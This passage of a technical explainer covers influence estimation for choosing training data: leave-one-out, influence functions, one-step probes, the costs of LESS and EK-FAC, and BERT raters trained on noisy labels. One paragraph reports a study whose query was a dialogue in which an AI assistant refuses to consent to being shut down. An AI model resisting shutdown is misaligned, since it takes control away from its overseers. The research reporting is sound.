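# Predicting the influence of training examples with a small trained rater

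## What training influence is and what a rater predicts

The influence of a training example is how much training on it changes a model's loss on some other data. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a helpful example lowers it. Computing influence directly is slow, and for a large collection of text it can take more compute than training the model did. An influence rater is a small model that predicts influence from an example's text alone. It learns from a modest number of examples whose influence has already been computed directly.

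Suppose a team is partway through training a language model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The team has a pool (a stock of candidate training examples) of many millions of web pages but only enough computing time to train on about a fifth of them, so it must choose which to use. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, faced this choice with models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters and a large public collection of web text. At one point in the larger model's training, a page offering help with courses on driving telescopic forklifts had the second-highest influence score in a random sample of 80,000 pages. A human editor would probably not have picked that page, and it had ranked about 6,000th earlier in the same training run.

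### Leaving one example out

The most direct definition of influence compares two models. Train one on all the data and another on all the data except example x, then measure both on a fixed reference set, the data whose loss the team wants to lower. Yu and colleagues used LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in passages of text. The leave-one-out influence of x is

influence(x) = L(reference; trained without x) − L(reference; trained with x)

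where L is the loss. If the model does worse without x, the difference is positive and x was helpful. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call such examples proponents, and call the harmful ones opponents.

The definition is easy to understand but nearly useless in practice for a large model, because applying it requires one complete retraining per example. Two training runs on identical data also produce somewhat different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary at random, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one page among millions. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's effect to within a margin σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, so halving the margin requires about four times as many.

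### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut into deep learning from robust statistics, where researchers had long studied how far a few odd data points can sway an estimate. They do not delete the example. They ask what would happen if it counted very slightly more. Give x a small extra weight ε in the training loss, let the parameters settle at their new best values, and find the rate at which the reference loss changes as ε moves away from zero. The answer is the influence function:

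I(x) = −∇L(reference)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The symbols mean the following.

- ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on x rises as that parameter increases.
- ∇L(reference) is the same list for the reference set. The raised T means that one multiplies the two lists on either side entry by entry and adds up the products, after H⁻¹ has acted on the second.
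- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives of the average training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

All of these are computed at one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters at some moment in training.

In the formula, the product −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the best parameters would shift per unit of extra weight on x. Multiplying by the reference gradient converts that shift into a change in the reference loss. The Hessian accounts for how the other training examples limit the shift. Where the loss curves steeply, x can move the parameters only a little. Koh and Liang tested this on a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many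 of those images actually did harm. For a model with a billion parameters, however, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or drop it.

The minus sign often causes confusion. Suppose a model has one parameter, the reference gradient is 2, the gradient on x is 3 and the Hessian is 6. Then I(x) = −2 × (1/6) × 3 = −1. The value is negative because giving x more weight lowers the reference loss, so x is helpful. Removing x from a training set of n examples changes its weight by −1/n. With n = 1,000, removal would raise the loss by about 0.001, which is a positive leave-one-out influence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change of sign to this difference between adding weight and removing the example, and omits the minus from its formula. Yu and colleagues also reverse the sign, so that the pages worth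 keeping get high scores. From here on, positive influence means that an example is helpful.

### What "exact" influence usually means

Koh and Liang derived the formula for a loss shaped like a single smooth bowl, with the model at the bottom. The formula works well when those conditions hold. They tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retraining it each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

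Neural networks break both assumptions because their loss has many valleys and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the bottom of one. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence estimates with retraining and found a poor match for networks. They split the mismatch into five parts and found that most of it arose because the two methods measure different things, with little due to numerical error. For instance, retraining from scratch may end in a different valley, and when retraining instead continues an unfinished run, much of the measured change comes from the extra training rather than from removing the example. They argue that the influence function estimates a more local effect, roughly how the model would change if it were made to fit one example less well while its other predictions stayed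 close to what they were.

The local quantity still picks out data that matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to rank the sentences in a training corpus by how much they helped a language model learn particular grammatical patterns. They set aside the sentences that displayed a pattern outright, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. Across 15 patterns, accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they deleted a matched random group. This is good evidence about large groups of sentences, but much weaker evidence that any single sentence's score is right.

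Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute an exact version of the influence function by differentiating backwards through every step of the training run, with all randomness held fixed. When they removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, their predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, against 0.25 for earlier methods. But Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that the method needs a separate backward pass through the whole run for every prediction one wants to explain.

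In papers on raters, "oracle" or "ground truth" influence usually means an expensive estimate, and the type of estimate varies. Yu and colleagues use a one-step probe, in which they train the current model on a page for one step and measure the change in the reference loss. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, use the similarity in direction between two gradients, computed on a small set of add-on parameters and without the Hessian. They state that they "do not compute exact influence". A rater's accuracy is therefore its agreement with such estimates, and a rater could match them perfectly and still mispredict what retraining would do.

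How much this matters depends on the use. A team in the middle of a training run wants to know what page x would do to its current model. A one-step probe is arguably more relevant to that question than leave-one-out retraining, since the team doesn't plan to start again without x. But the probe measures the effect of one page in one step, whereas training combines the effects of many pages over a long time.

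### One number per example, or one per pair

Influence is always defined relative to a target. When the target is a reference set, the team averages the loss over all the reference data. Each page in the pool then gets a single number, which is what one wants when choosing training data.

Other researchers start from a query, a single example, and look for its causes in the training data. One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The researchers searched part of the pretraining data for the passages that contributed most to it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top result was a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results only shared short strings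 of words with the dialogue. Influence here is measured between a training passage and a query, so the same passages would rank differently for another query. With k queries and n training examples there are k × n numbers, which Chen and colleagues arrange in an influence matrix.

Averaging turns the influences for individual pairs into a single number per page. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so under the influence function a page's influence on a reference set is its mean influence on the members of that set. Kachler and colleagues average over queries in this way when they test how well their model ranks a pool. The individual influences can't be recovered from the average, since a page that strongly helps one query and strongly harms another may have an average influence of zero.

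Influence scores depend on the reference set. Yu and colleagues found that the share of pages with positive influence was more than 20% higher with LAMBADA than with sets of science questions or instructions, perhaps because predicting words in a passage is so close to what pretraining does. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) use no reference set. They score an example by how far its update moves the parameters towards their values at the end of the run. This requires the final parameters, so it is better suited to studying a finished run than to selecting data for one in progress.

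### The four steps

Koh and Liang's paper appeared in 2017. In 2024, Yu and colleagues applied a small trained rater to pretraining data, using a four-step procedure. Some of the figures come from the description in *DAiSy* (2026), a later paper that reran the method.

1. Label a sample. At the first selection point, compute influence the expensive way for 80,000 pages, and for 20,000 at each later one.
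2. Train the rater. Fine-tune a small model to predict the influence label from the text of the page, keeping back a tenth of the labelled pages as a test.
3. Score the pool. Run the rater over a fresh set of candidates, five times as large as the next stage of training requires.
4. Use the scores. Keep a fifth of the candidates by a random draw that favours high scores, which preserves some variety, and train on them until the next selection point.

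For queries the last step differs: one might remove the passages behind toxic answers, or look for the source of a factual claim.

Yu and colleagues use BERT-base as their rater. It has about 110 million parameters and is the best-known of a family of models called encoders. An encoder processes a whole passage at once, so its representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it. It outputs a list of numbers that represents the passage, and a small extra layer can turn that list into one score. Chatbots mostly use decoders, which work from left to right and predict the next word. Scoring a page with BERT takes one forward pass through a small network and no gradients. But the rater's only input is the text, so it can learn what is particular to the target model, the model whose training data the team is scoring, only from the labels. The forklift page's text did not change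 when the page rose from about 6,000th place to second, so a rater could have learned about the move only from new labels.

A text-quality classifier can have the same size and design as a rater, but it is trained to reproduce a larger model's scores for pages, such as the educational score from 0 to 5 discussed in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), or to recognise pages that resemble a chosen high-quality collection, as in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025). Its training uses no measurements of the target model. A proxy model is a smaller language model whose gradients are used in place of the target's. For example, Kachler and colleagues ran gradient methods on models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters in place of one with 4 billion. A proxy model still needs a backward pass for every example.

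The usual measure of a rater's accuracy is the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the influence labels of pages it has not seen. To compute it, rank the pages once by label and once by prediction, and compare the two rankings. With no ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pages and d is the difference between a page's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Suppose five pages have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the rater puts them at 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The rater of Yu and colleagues reached about 0.7 some 40,000 steps into training.

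Ranks suit the task because selection depends on which pages score highest and hardly at all on the size of the scores. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives this reason for preferring Spearman correlation to Pearson, which measures how closely two sets of values fit a straight line. Pearson also varied more in its experiments. However, a swap between two useless pages lowers Spearman as much as a swap between two excellent ones, so two raters with the same correlation can differ in how well they find the best fifth of a pool.

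## Why influence is too costly to compute for every example

Researchers have found ways to avoid most of the computation needed to measure influence, but nearly all of these methods still require the target model to process every candidate page. When the pool is several times larger than the data the team will train on, this usually takes more compute than the training itself.

Yu and colleagues trained their larger model, which has 1 billion parameters, for 50,000 steps on batches of 512 pages, each 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The run took four days on eight GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. It used 768 GPU-hours to train on 25.6 million pages, or about 0.11 seconds of one GPU's time per page. The team chose new data every 10,000 steps, so each stage used 5.12 million pages. They kept a fifth of the candidates, so each pool held 25.6 million pages,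 as many as the whole run trained on.

### Retraining and the Hessian

Leave-one-out retraining for a single pool would take 25.6 million runs of 768 GPU-hours each, or about 20 billion GPU-hours, which is more than two million years on one GPU.

The influence function replaces these runs with a formula, but the formula contains the inverse Hessian. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes O(np² + p³) operations for n training examples and p parameters, where O means that constant factors are left out. Each example contributes a table of p² second derivatives, which gives the first term, and inverting the finished table gives the second. With a billion parameters, p³ is 10²⁷, about six million times the number of operations Yu and colleagues used to train their model.

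Koh and Liang avoided the table altogether. The formula never needs H⁻¹ by itself, only the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient. A program can multiply the Hessian by any list of numbers v without writing the Hessian down, because Hv is simply the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. On a single example this takes about as long as computing a gradient. To get from products with H to a product with H⁻¹, one starts with s₀ = v and repeats

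s_j = v + (I − H) s_{j−1}

where I is the identity table, which leaves a list unchanged. After enough rounds s_j settles at H⁻¹v, provided that the loss has been scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. With one parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 2, the successive values are 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4, which is 2 divided by 0.5. If H is 0.01 instead, the error shrinks by only 1% a round, and it takes more than 450 rounds to come within 1% of the answer. Large networks have many such nearly flat directions. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of rounds, each at least as expensive as a gradient.

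The amount of computation also depends on the order of the work. Koh and Liang apply H⁻¹ to the reference gradient once, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient. For their classifier of handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 rounds gave accurate answers. That is 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the 55,000 training images. If 50,000 products were also enough for the billion-parameter model, they would add about 0.2% to the computation needed for 25.6 million gradients. The Hessian therefore adds little computation for a team with one reference set and a large pool, but a lot for a team with many queries, since each query needs its own H⁻¹v.

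### One gradient for every candidate

That leaves the gradient of each page to compute. A forward pass produces the model's predictions and the loss. A backward pass then works back through the layers to find how the loss depends on each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a gradient takes about as many operations as three forward passes. Training on the page requires the same two passes, followed by a parameter update that takes comparatively little compute.

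If a team keeps a fraction f of the pool, scoring the pool with gradients takes about 1/f times as much compute as training on the pages it keeps. That is five times as much at 20% and twenty times as much at 5%. For the billion-parameter model, scoring one pool would take about 768 GPU-hours, while training on the selected pages takes about 154.

Scoring every example with the model's own gradients takes enough compute to train on every example once. Yin and Rush (2024) therefore conclude in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* that gradient-based selection can never be the best use of a fixed amount of compute when the scoring model and the trained model are the same size. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that all selection methods eventually reach the performance of training on the full dataset and never exceed it. That assumption can fail because some data make the model worse.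 In pretraining, few teams would want to train on the entire pool in any case.

One-step probes, which Yu and colleagues use as influence labels, take even more compute. After each trial step, the model must compute its loss on 1,024 reference examples, and each probe takes about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. Probing all 25.6 million pages would take 64 million seconds, or about 17,800 GPU-hours, which is about 115 times the compute used by the training stage it is meant to improve. On the team's eight GPUs, the probing would take three months, while the training stage takes 19 hours.

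Storing the gradients is a further problem. With a single fixed reference set, a program can multiply each gradient by the prepared reference list, record the resulting number and discard the gradient. But if new queries arrive later, each batch requires another pass over the data unless the gradients were stored. At 16 bits (two bytes) per entry, one gradient of a billion-parameter model takes 2 gigabytes, so the gradients for 25.6 million pages take about 51 petabytes, or 51 million gigabytes. Compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers reduces the total to about 0.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

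### A measured case: LESS

The figure of 8,192 numbers comes from *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method, also called LESS, for choosing fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Given a handful of samples of a particular skill, the method looks for examples that build that skill. It has four steps.

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the candidates, passing over them four times and saving a checkpoint after each pass.
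2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compare the direction of each candidate's gradient with that of the samples' average gradient, and add up the similarities over the four checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate (the size of the training steps).
4. Keep the 5% of candidates with the highest totals.

The method compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths, because short answers tend to have larger gradients. Without this correction, it picked too many examples with short answers, and the trained models did much worse.

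Computing the gradients for about 270,000 candidates with a 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. The comparison in step 3 then took less than a minute. The compressed gradients filled 17.7 gigabytes, because each example needs 8,192 two-byte numbers at each of four checkpoints. This much compute and storage is tolerable for a one-off job of this size, and in most comparisons the selected 5% trained a better model than the full dataset did.

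In pretraining, selecting data with LESS can take far more compute than training the model. Yu and colleagues compared LESS with their own rater on a model with 410 million parameters. Training alone took 6.35 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications). With LESS the total rose to 246.35 × 10¹⁹, so selection took 38 times as much compute as training. They did not try LESS on their larger model. A pool five times the size of the training data explains a factor of five, and using four checkpoints, if Yu and colleagues kept that setting, brings it to twenty. The remaining factor of two may mean that LESS scored a larger pool. The extra compute made little difference to average accuracy over nine tests, which was 44.6% with LESS and 44.5% with pages chosen at random.

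Using fewer checkpoints is the obvious way to save computation. In fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues found that selecting data with one checkpoint gave an average score of 47.8 on three tests, compared with 49.3 for four checkpoints and 46.0 for random selection. One checkpoint therefore gave a little over half of the gain with a quarter of the gradient computation.

### What newer estimators save

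Most work since Koh and Liang has reduced memory use, the size of gradients or the computation needed for the Hessian. It has done much less to reduce the computation needed to pass every page through the model.

Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian with **EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 17 million parameters, the full Hessian block would have around 280 trillion entries, whereas the two smaller matrices have about 17 million each. Inverting them takes O(M³ + P³) operations for M inputs and P outputs. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature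 along each axis defined by the two matrices by measuring how large the gradients are in that direction.

Once these tables exist, every query can use them instead of repeating thousands of rounds of multiplication. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older iterative method and much faster. On a tiny model with about 1.6 million parameters, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* reports that fitting took 1.2 hours, done once, and each pairwise calculation then took 3.6 seconds. Another approximation, Arnoldi iteration, took about 120 times as long per pair and gave poor estimates. But EK-FAC still needs the gradient of every training passage, so Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They warn that they probably missed passages more influential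 than the ones they found.

**Random projection** shrinks the gradients. It uses a list r of random signs, +1 or −1, one for each parameter, and replaces a gradient g with the single number r·g, the sum of g's entries with those signs applied. A second gradient h becomes r·h. The product (r·g)(r·h) equals the true product g·h plus many cross terms with random signs, which average out to zero. One such product is too noisy to use, but the average over a few thousand random sign lists approximates g·h fairly well. TRAK (2023) uses this technique to scale up influence estimation, and LESS uses it too. LoGra, a later method, projects a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately, which exploits the same structure as EK-FAC. All of these methods start with a forward and a backward pass.

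**LoRA gradients** cover fewer parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Xia and colleagues, these held less than 2% of the parameters. The gradients are smaller too, but the backward pass still has to go through all the frozen layers to reach the added matrices. It can skip computing gradients for the frozen parameters, which is roughly half of its work. A LoRA gradient therefore takes about as much compute as two forward passes, instead of three for a full gradient.

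**One-bit projection** saves the most storage. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses EK-FAC and the training gradients to find the directions that matter most for influence. It then records only whether each gradient points forwards or backwards along each direction, plus one number per layer component for the typical size. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cuts a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. The loss of precision does little damage because the space saved makes room for many more directions. On GPT-2, a small language model, the method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than rival methods did with 1,536 kilobytes.

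The time hardly changed, however. On one B200, a recent high-end GPU, computing and storing each example's compressed gradient took 0.247 seconds with the one-bit method and 0.278 seconds with LoGra. At the faster speed, 25.6 million examples would take about 1,760 GPU-hours.

**Forward-pass estimation** removes the backward pass. In the influence function, the list H⁻¹∇L(reference) is the same for every candidate, and it is also a direction in which the parameters could move. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, estimate this direction once, without any backward passes, and then shift the model a small distance α along it. Call the shift Δ. A candidate's score comes from the change in its own loss:

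[L(x; θ + αΔ) − L(x; θ)] / α

Here θ denotes the current parameters. For small α, this ratio approximates ∇L(x)·Δ, the product used in the influence function. Computing the ratio takes two forward passes per candidate.

Judging by the number of operations, two forward passes should take two-thirds as long as a full gradient. He and colleagues measured a similar saving on a 70-million-parameter model, where scoring 200,000 examples took 22.5 hours instead of 37.6. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the time fell only from 43 hours to 40, and longer preparation cancelled that saving. This is probably because they used LoRA on the larger model, where a gradient already takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. The clearer benefit is in memory, since a forward pass does not have to keep the intermediate results that a backward pass needs. In one variant, peak memory during preparation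 fell from 34 gigabytes to 13. That may let a team use a cheaper GPU, but it does little to reduce GPU-hours.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate influence without the Hessian or the gradients of individual examples. They move the parameters at random near the checkpoint and record the loss on every training example and every query after each move. If the loss on x and the loss on a query tend to rise and fall together, x is helpful to that query. One set of random moves works for all pairs of examples, and even for all pairs of single tokens, for which EK-FAC would be impractical. But each move requires a forward pass over all the data, so with more than three moves, the forward passes alone take more compute than one gradient per example. Kreer and colleagues recommend EK-FAC for large-scale work on whole passages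 with many queries.

### When a rater is worth having

A rater avoids the remaining computation because the target model never has to process most of the pool. BERT-base has about a ninth as many parameters as the billion-parameter model and needs only a forward pass, so it scores a page with roughly a twenty-seventh of the compute the larger model needs for a gradient. Yu and colleagues scored all their pools with about 8% of the compute they used for training.

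The rater's training labels also take compute, which offsets some or all of this saving. A one-step probe takes as long as about 23 gradients, so the 80,000 labels at the first selection point take as much compute as about 1.9 million gradients. If the pool is smaller than about two million pages, computing a gradient for every page takes less compute than using a rater. Xia and colleagues, with 270,000 candidates and four checkpoints, needed about 1.1 million gradients, and a rater trained on 80,000 probes would have taken more compute. For a pool of 25.6 million pages, the labels take 56 GPU-hours, compared with 768 for the gradients. Later selection points use a quarter as many labels, so the break-even point falls to about half a million pages, and labels that took less compute would lower it further.

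This calculation covers only compute, and a rater's scores contain errors that a direct calculation doesn't have. Yin and Rush offer some evidence that a score that takes little compute can still be the better choice. They fine-tuned over 600 models and counted the compute each selection method used. One method used a small encoder with 220 million parameters to find examples similar in meaning to the target task, which took about 1/190 as much compute as LESS. LESS gave the best results when they counted only training compute, but when they included selection, the encoder and an even simpler word-matching method beat it for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS came out ahead only when a 7-billion-parameter model chose data for one with 70 billion. From their fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that gradient selection is worth its compute only when the model being trained is about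 ten times larger than the one choosing the data. Their encoder measured similarity rather than influence, so the result is stronger evidence that a rater can save compute than that its scores are accurate.

Stored gradients are a strong alternative to a rater when the target model is finished, because a single pass over the data can serve any number of later queries. Yin and Rush found that the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model had to be reused for about 20 tasks before LESS beat methods that need less compute. During a training run, the gradients belong to one checkpoint, so 10,000 steps later the team would need to compute them all again, while a rater would need only a fresh batch of labels. The case for a rater is therefore strongest in pretraining, where the pool runs to many millions of pages, the reference set stays fixed and the model keeps changing.

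## Making and checking influence labels for a small sample

Yu and colleagues label their sample of pages with one-step probes, returning to the same checkpoint before each new page. They derive the calculation from the influence function, although it contains no Hessian or products of gradients, and the derivation shows what a label leaves out.

### From the influence function to the probe

Let M* be a fully trained model, whose parameters minimise the average loss over n training examples. Let M_ε be the model whose parameters minimise that average loss plus ε times the loss on a new page x, where ε is small.

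1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small move would lower the loss further. So at M_ε, the average gradient over the n examples plus ε∇L(x) equals zero.
2. This holds for every small ε, so the sum does not change as ε grows from zero. Its rate of change is H·(dM_ε/dε) + ∇L(x), which must also be zero. Therefore dM_ε/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(x). Multiplying by the reference gradient gives the influence function I(x).
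3. Adding x to the training data as an ordinary example corresponds to ε = 1/n. Call the resulting model M_x. Its parameters differ from those of M* by about −(1/n)H⁻¹∇L(x).
4. Substituting this difference into the influence function gives I(x) ≈ n∇L(reference)ᵀ(M_x − M*).
5. A gradient multiplied by a small move approximates the change in loss that the move causes. So I(x) ≈ n[L(reference | M_x) − L(reference | M*)].

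Only two losses remain. The factor n is the same for every page and does not affect the ranking. But finding M_x still requires retraining, so Yu and colleagues make two substitutions. They replace M* with the current, unfinished model M, and M_x with M after one training step on x. With the sign reversed, this gives the label:

label(x) = L(reference | M) − L(reference | M after one step on x)

Suppose the current model has a loss of 3.2000 on the reference set. The table shows invented losses after one step on each of three texts.

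| Text | Loss after one step | Label | Normalised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 3.1991 | 0.0009 | 1.31 |
| Product page | 3.1999 | 0.0001 | −0.19 |
| Garbled text | 3.2004 | −0.0004 | −1.12 |

Numbers this small are awkward targets for a regression, so Yu and colleagues normalise the labels before training the rater. The last column uses the most common method, which subtracts the mean label (0.0002) and divides by the standard deviation (0.000535). The ranking stays the same, but the sign no longer separates helpful pages from harmful ones. For example, the product page is slightly helpful, but its normalised label is negative because it helps less than the average text. A team that wanted to discard every harmful page would also need to keep the original labels.

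### What the derivation assumes

The training loss curves upwards in every direction at M*, but partway through training it curves downwards in some directions, and there H⁻¹ gives the wrong sign. With one parameter and a curvature of −0.5, for example, −H⁻¹∇L(x) moves the parameter in the direction that raises the loss on x. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 1, the curvature becomes 0.5 and the parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss. Yu and colleagues rely on damping to justify applying the formula to an unfinished model. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such fixes also shift the formula away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to estimate.

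Using one step to approximate the effect of including x throughout training is a bigger assumption. In plain gradient descent, one step on x moves the parameters by −η∇L(x), where η is the learning rate. The damped influence function would move them by −(1/n)(H + λI)⁻¹∇L(x). In general, the two moves point in the same direction only if λ is so large that the Hessian H hardly matters. For a small step, the label is therefore about η∇L(reference)·∇L(x), which is the influence function without its Hessian. In Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits, leaving out the Hessian made harmful images look helpful.

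This may matter less in a real training run. Yu and colleagues give a step of Adam as their example, and Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which partly compensates for steep directions.

The third assumption is additivity. Ideally, Yu and colleagues would find the batch of pages that lowers the reference loss most, but there are far too many possible batches to try. They therefore label pages one at a time and treat the effect of a batch as the sum of the effects of its pages. This can fail when a batch contains two copies of a page with a high label. Both copies get the same label, but the model learns less from the second after training on the first. Yu and colleagues list this assumption among the main limitations of their work. Some later methods label whole groups of pages instead.

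### Checks on the probe

Yu and colleagues tested whether a page's label depends on the other pages in its batch by repeating the probes with batches of 16 pages. They drew 80,000 batches from a sample of 80,000 pages, so each page appeared in 16 batches on average. For each batch, they recorded which pages it contained and how much one training step on it changed the reference loss. They then used LASSO, a form of linear regression, to give each page a number so that the numbers for the pages in a batch add up to roughly the batch's effect. LASSO also penalises the total size of the numbers, which sets many of them to zero and makes the problem easier to solve when data are scarce.

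Yu and colleagues compared the recovered numbers with the labels from single-page probes and concluded that batch size makes little difference as long as both come from the same checkpoint. This supports the assumption that the effects of pages in one small batch add up. In plain gradient descent, however, the gradient of a batch is the average of its pages' gradients, so the effects should nearly add up anyway when the step is small. The comparison does not test whether they still add up over the thousands of steps that follow.

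Besides LAMBADA, they used two other reference sets: ARC-E, a set of fairly easy science questions, and FLAN, a large and varied collection of instructions. They presented the ARC-E questions both as multiple choice and with the answer written out. The labels varied widely from page to page under every reference set. More pages had positive labels when the model had to write out the answer than when it had to pick a letter. This fits their view that more pages look helpful when the reference task resembles pretraining.

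To test whether the labels were useful, they trained the 410-million-parameter model for a final 200 steps on pages sampled according to each set of labels. Probing enough pages for a longer stage would have taken too much computation. Average accuracy over the nine tests was 45.9% with LAMBADA, 46.0% with FLAN, and 45.5% and 45.8% with the two forms of ARC-E. If the errors on the nine tests are independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so these differences could easily be chance. The differences on individual tests were larger. The model scored 45.1% on ARC-E with FLAN and 42.2% with LAMBADA, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 56.2% with FLAN and 59.1% with LAMBADA. The choice of reference set therefore seems to affect which tests the model does well on more than its average accuracy.

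A similar experiment compared the probes with DsDm, an earlier method that estimates influence from the compressed gradients of a separate, already trained model. Pages chosen directly by their probe labels gave an average of 45.6%, pages chosen by the rater 45.4%, and pages chosen by DsDm 44.8%. Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage over DsDm to the probes using the current model and taking a real training step, where DsDm makes several approximations. The 0.8-point gap between the probe labels and DsDm is suggestive but not large compared with the standard errors. The rater did almost as well as the labels it learned from, so predicting labels from text lost little accuracy in this test.

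Yu and colleagues defend LAMBADA as a reference set by showing that accuracy on it had a Spearman correlation of 0.877 with average accuracy on the nine tests across checkpoints. The correlation was lower for ARC-E and for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, although both are among the nine. But a language model improves at most things as it trains, so any test whose scores rise steadily during training would correlate with the average. The correlation therefore shows that LAMBADA is a good measure of progress, but not that data chosen to lower the loss on it will improve results on other tests.

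### Why noisy labels can be good enough

With a fixed amount of compute, a team can make many rough labels or a few precise ones. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Stochastic Amortization* for several measurements that take a lot of compute, including how much a training example contributes to a model's accuracy. "Amortization" here means training a model to predict the result of such a calculation, as a rater does. They found that rough labels work well as long as they are right on average.

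Suppose the true influence of a certain kind of page is 5, in some convenient unit, and a noisy procedure returns 2 half the time and 8 half the time. A regressor trained to minimise squared error looks for the prediction with the lowest average penalty. Predicting 5 gives a penalty of 9 every time. Predicting 6 gives 16 or 4, an average of 10. That is the same 9 plus 1, the square of the prediction's distance from the truth. In general, when labels are unbiased,

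average squared error against noisy labels = average squared error against the truth + variance of the noise

The last term does not depend on the prediction, so the prediction that minimises the left side also minimises the error against the true values, even though the regressor is never trained on them.

If the procedure returns 4 and 10 instead, the labels average 7, and the regressor learns to predict 7. Adding more labels brings its prediction closer to this wrong value. Covert and colleagues prove that, as training on biased labels approaches its optimum, the squared error against the true values approaches the squared bias.

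Noise in the labels slows training. For a linear model trained by gradient descent, Covert and colleagues bound the error remaining after T steps by a quantity that grows with the variance of the noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/(T + 1). Noisier labels therefore mean that the model needs more labels or more training to reach the same accuracy, and very heavy noise can in principle prevent it from learning. In their experiments on the value of training examples, training a predictor on noisy labels was generally more efficient than estimating each value separately once they had more than about a thousand examples.

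Some errors in influence labels vary at random, while others recur. Rounding errors in a tiny difference between two losses should mostly average out. But Yu and colleagues measure every label on the same 1,024 reference examples, so any peculiarity of that sample affects all the labels in the same way. Other raters learn from LoRA gradients, which could introduce a length bias. A rater trained on raw gradient products would probably learn to prefer short answers, because they tend to have larger gradients. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because all their training texts are 1,024 tokens long.

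A one-step probe gives nearly the same result each time for the same page and checkpoint, so most of its error is, strictly speaking, bias. But a small rater cannot learn a separate value for every page. If the probe overrates one forklift page and underrates a similar one for reasons that don't show in the text, the rater will tend to predict something in between. The rater will learn and repeat errors that follow a visible pattern, such as overrating a certain style.

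### Predicting the losses of retrained models

The checks by Yu and colleagues don't compare a page's label with the result of retraining without that page. Retraining once per page is impractical, so researchers usually test influence estimates on random subsets of the training data, as in the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

1. Draw K random subsets of the training data and train a separate model on each.
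2. Record each model's loss on a query.
3. Predict how the subsets will rank by adding up the influence scores of the examples in each one. A higher total predicts a lower loss.
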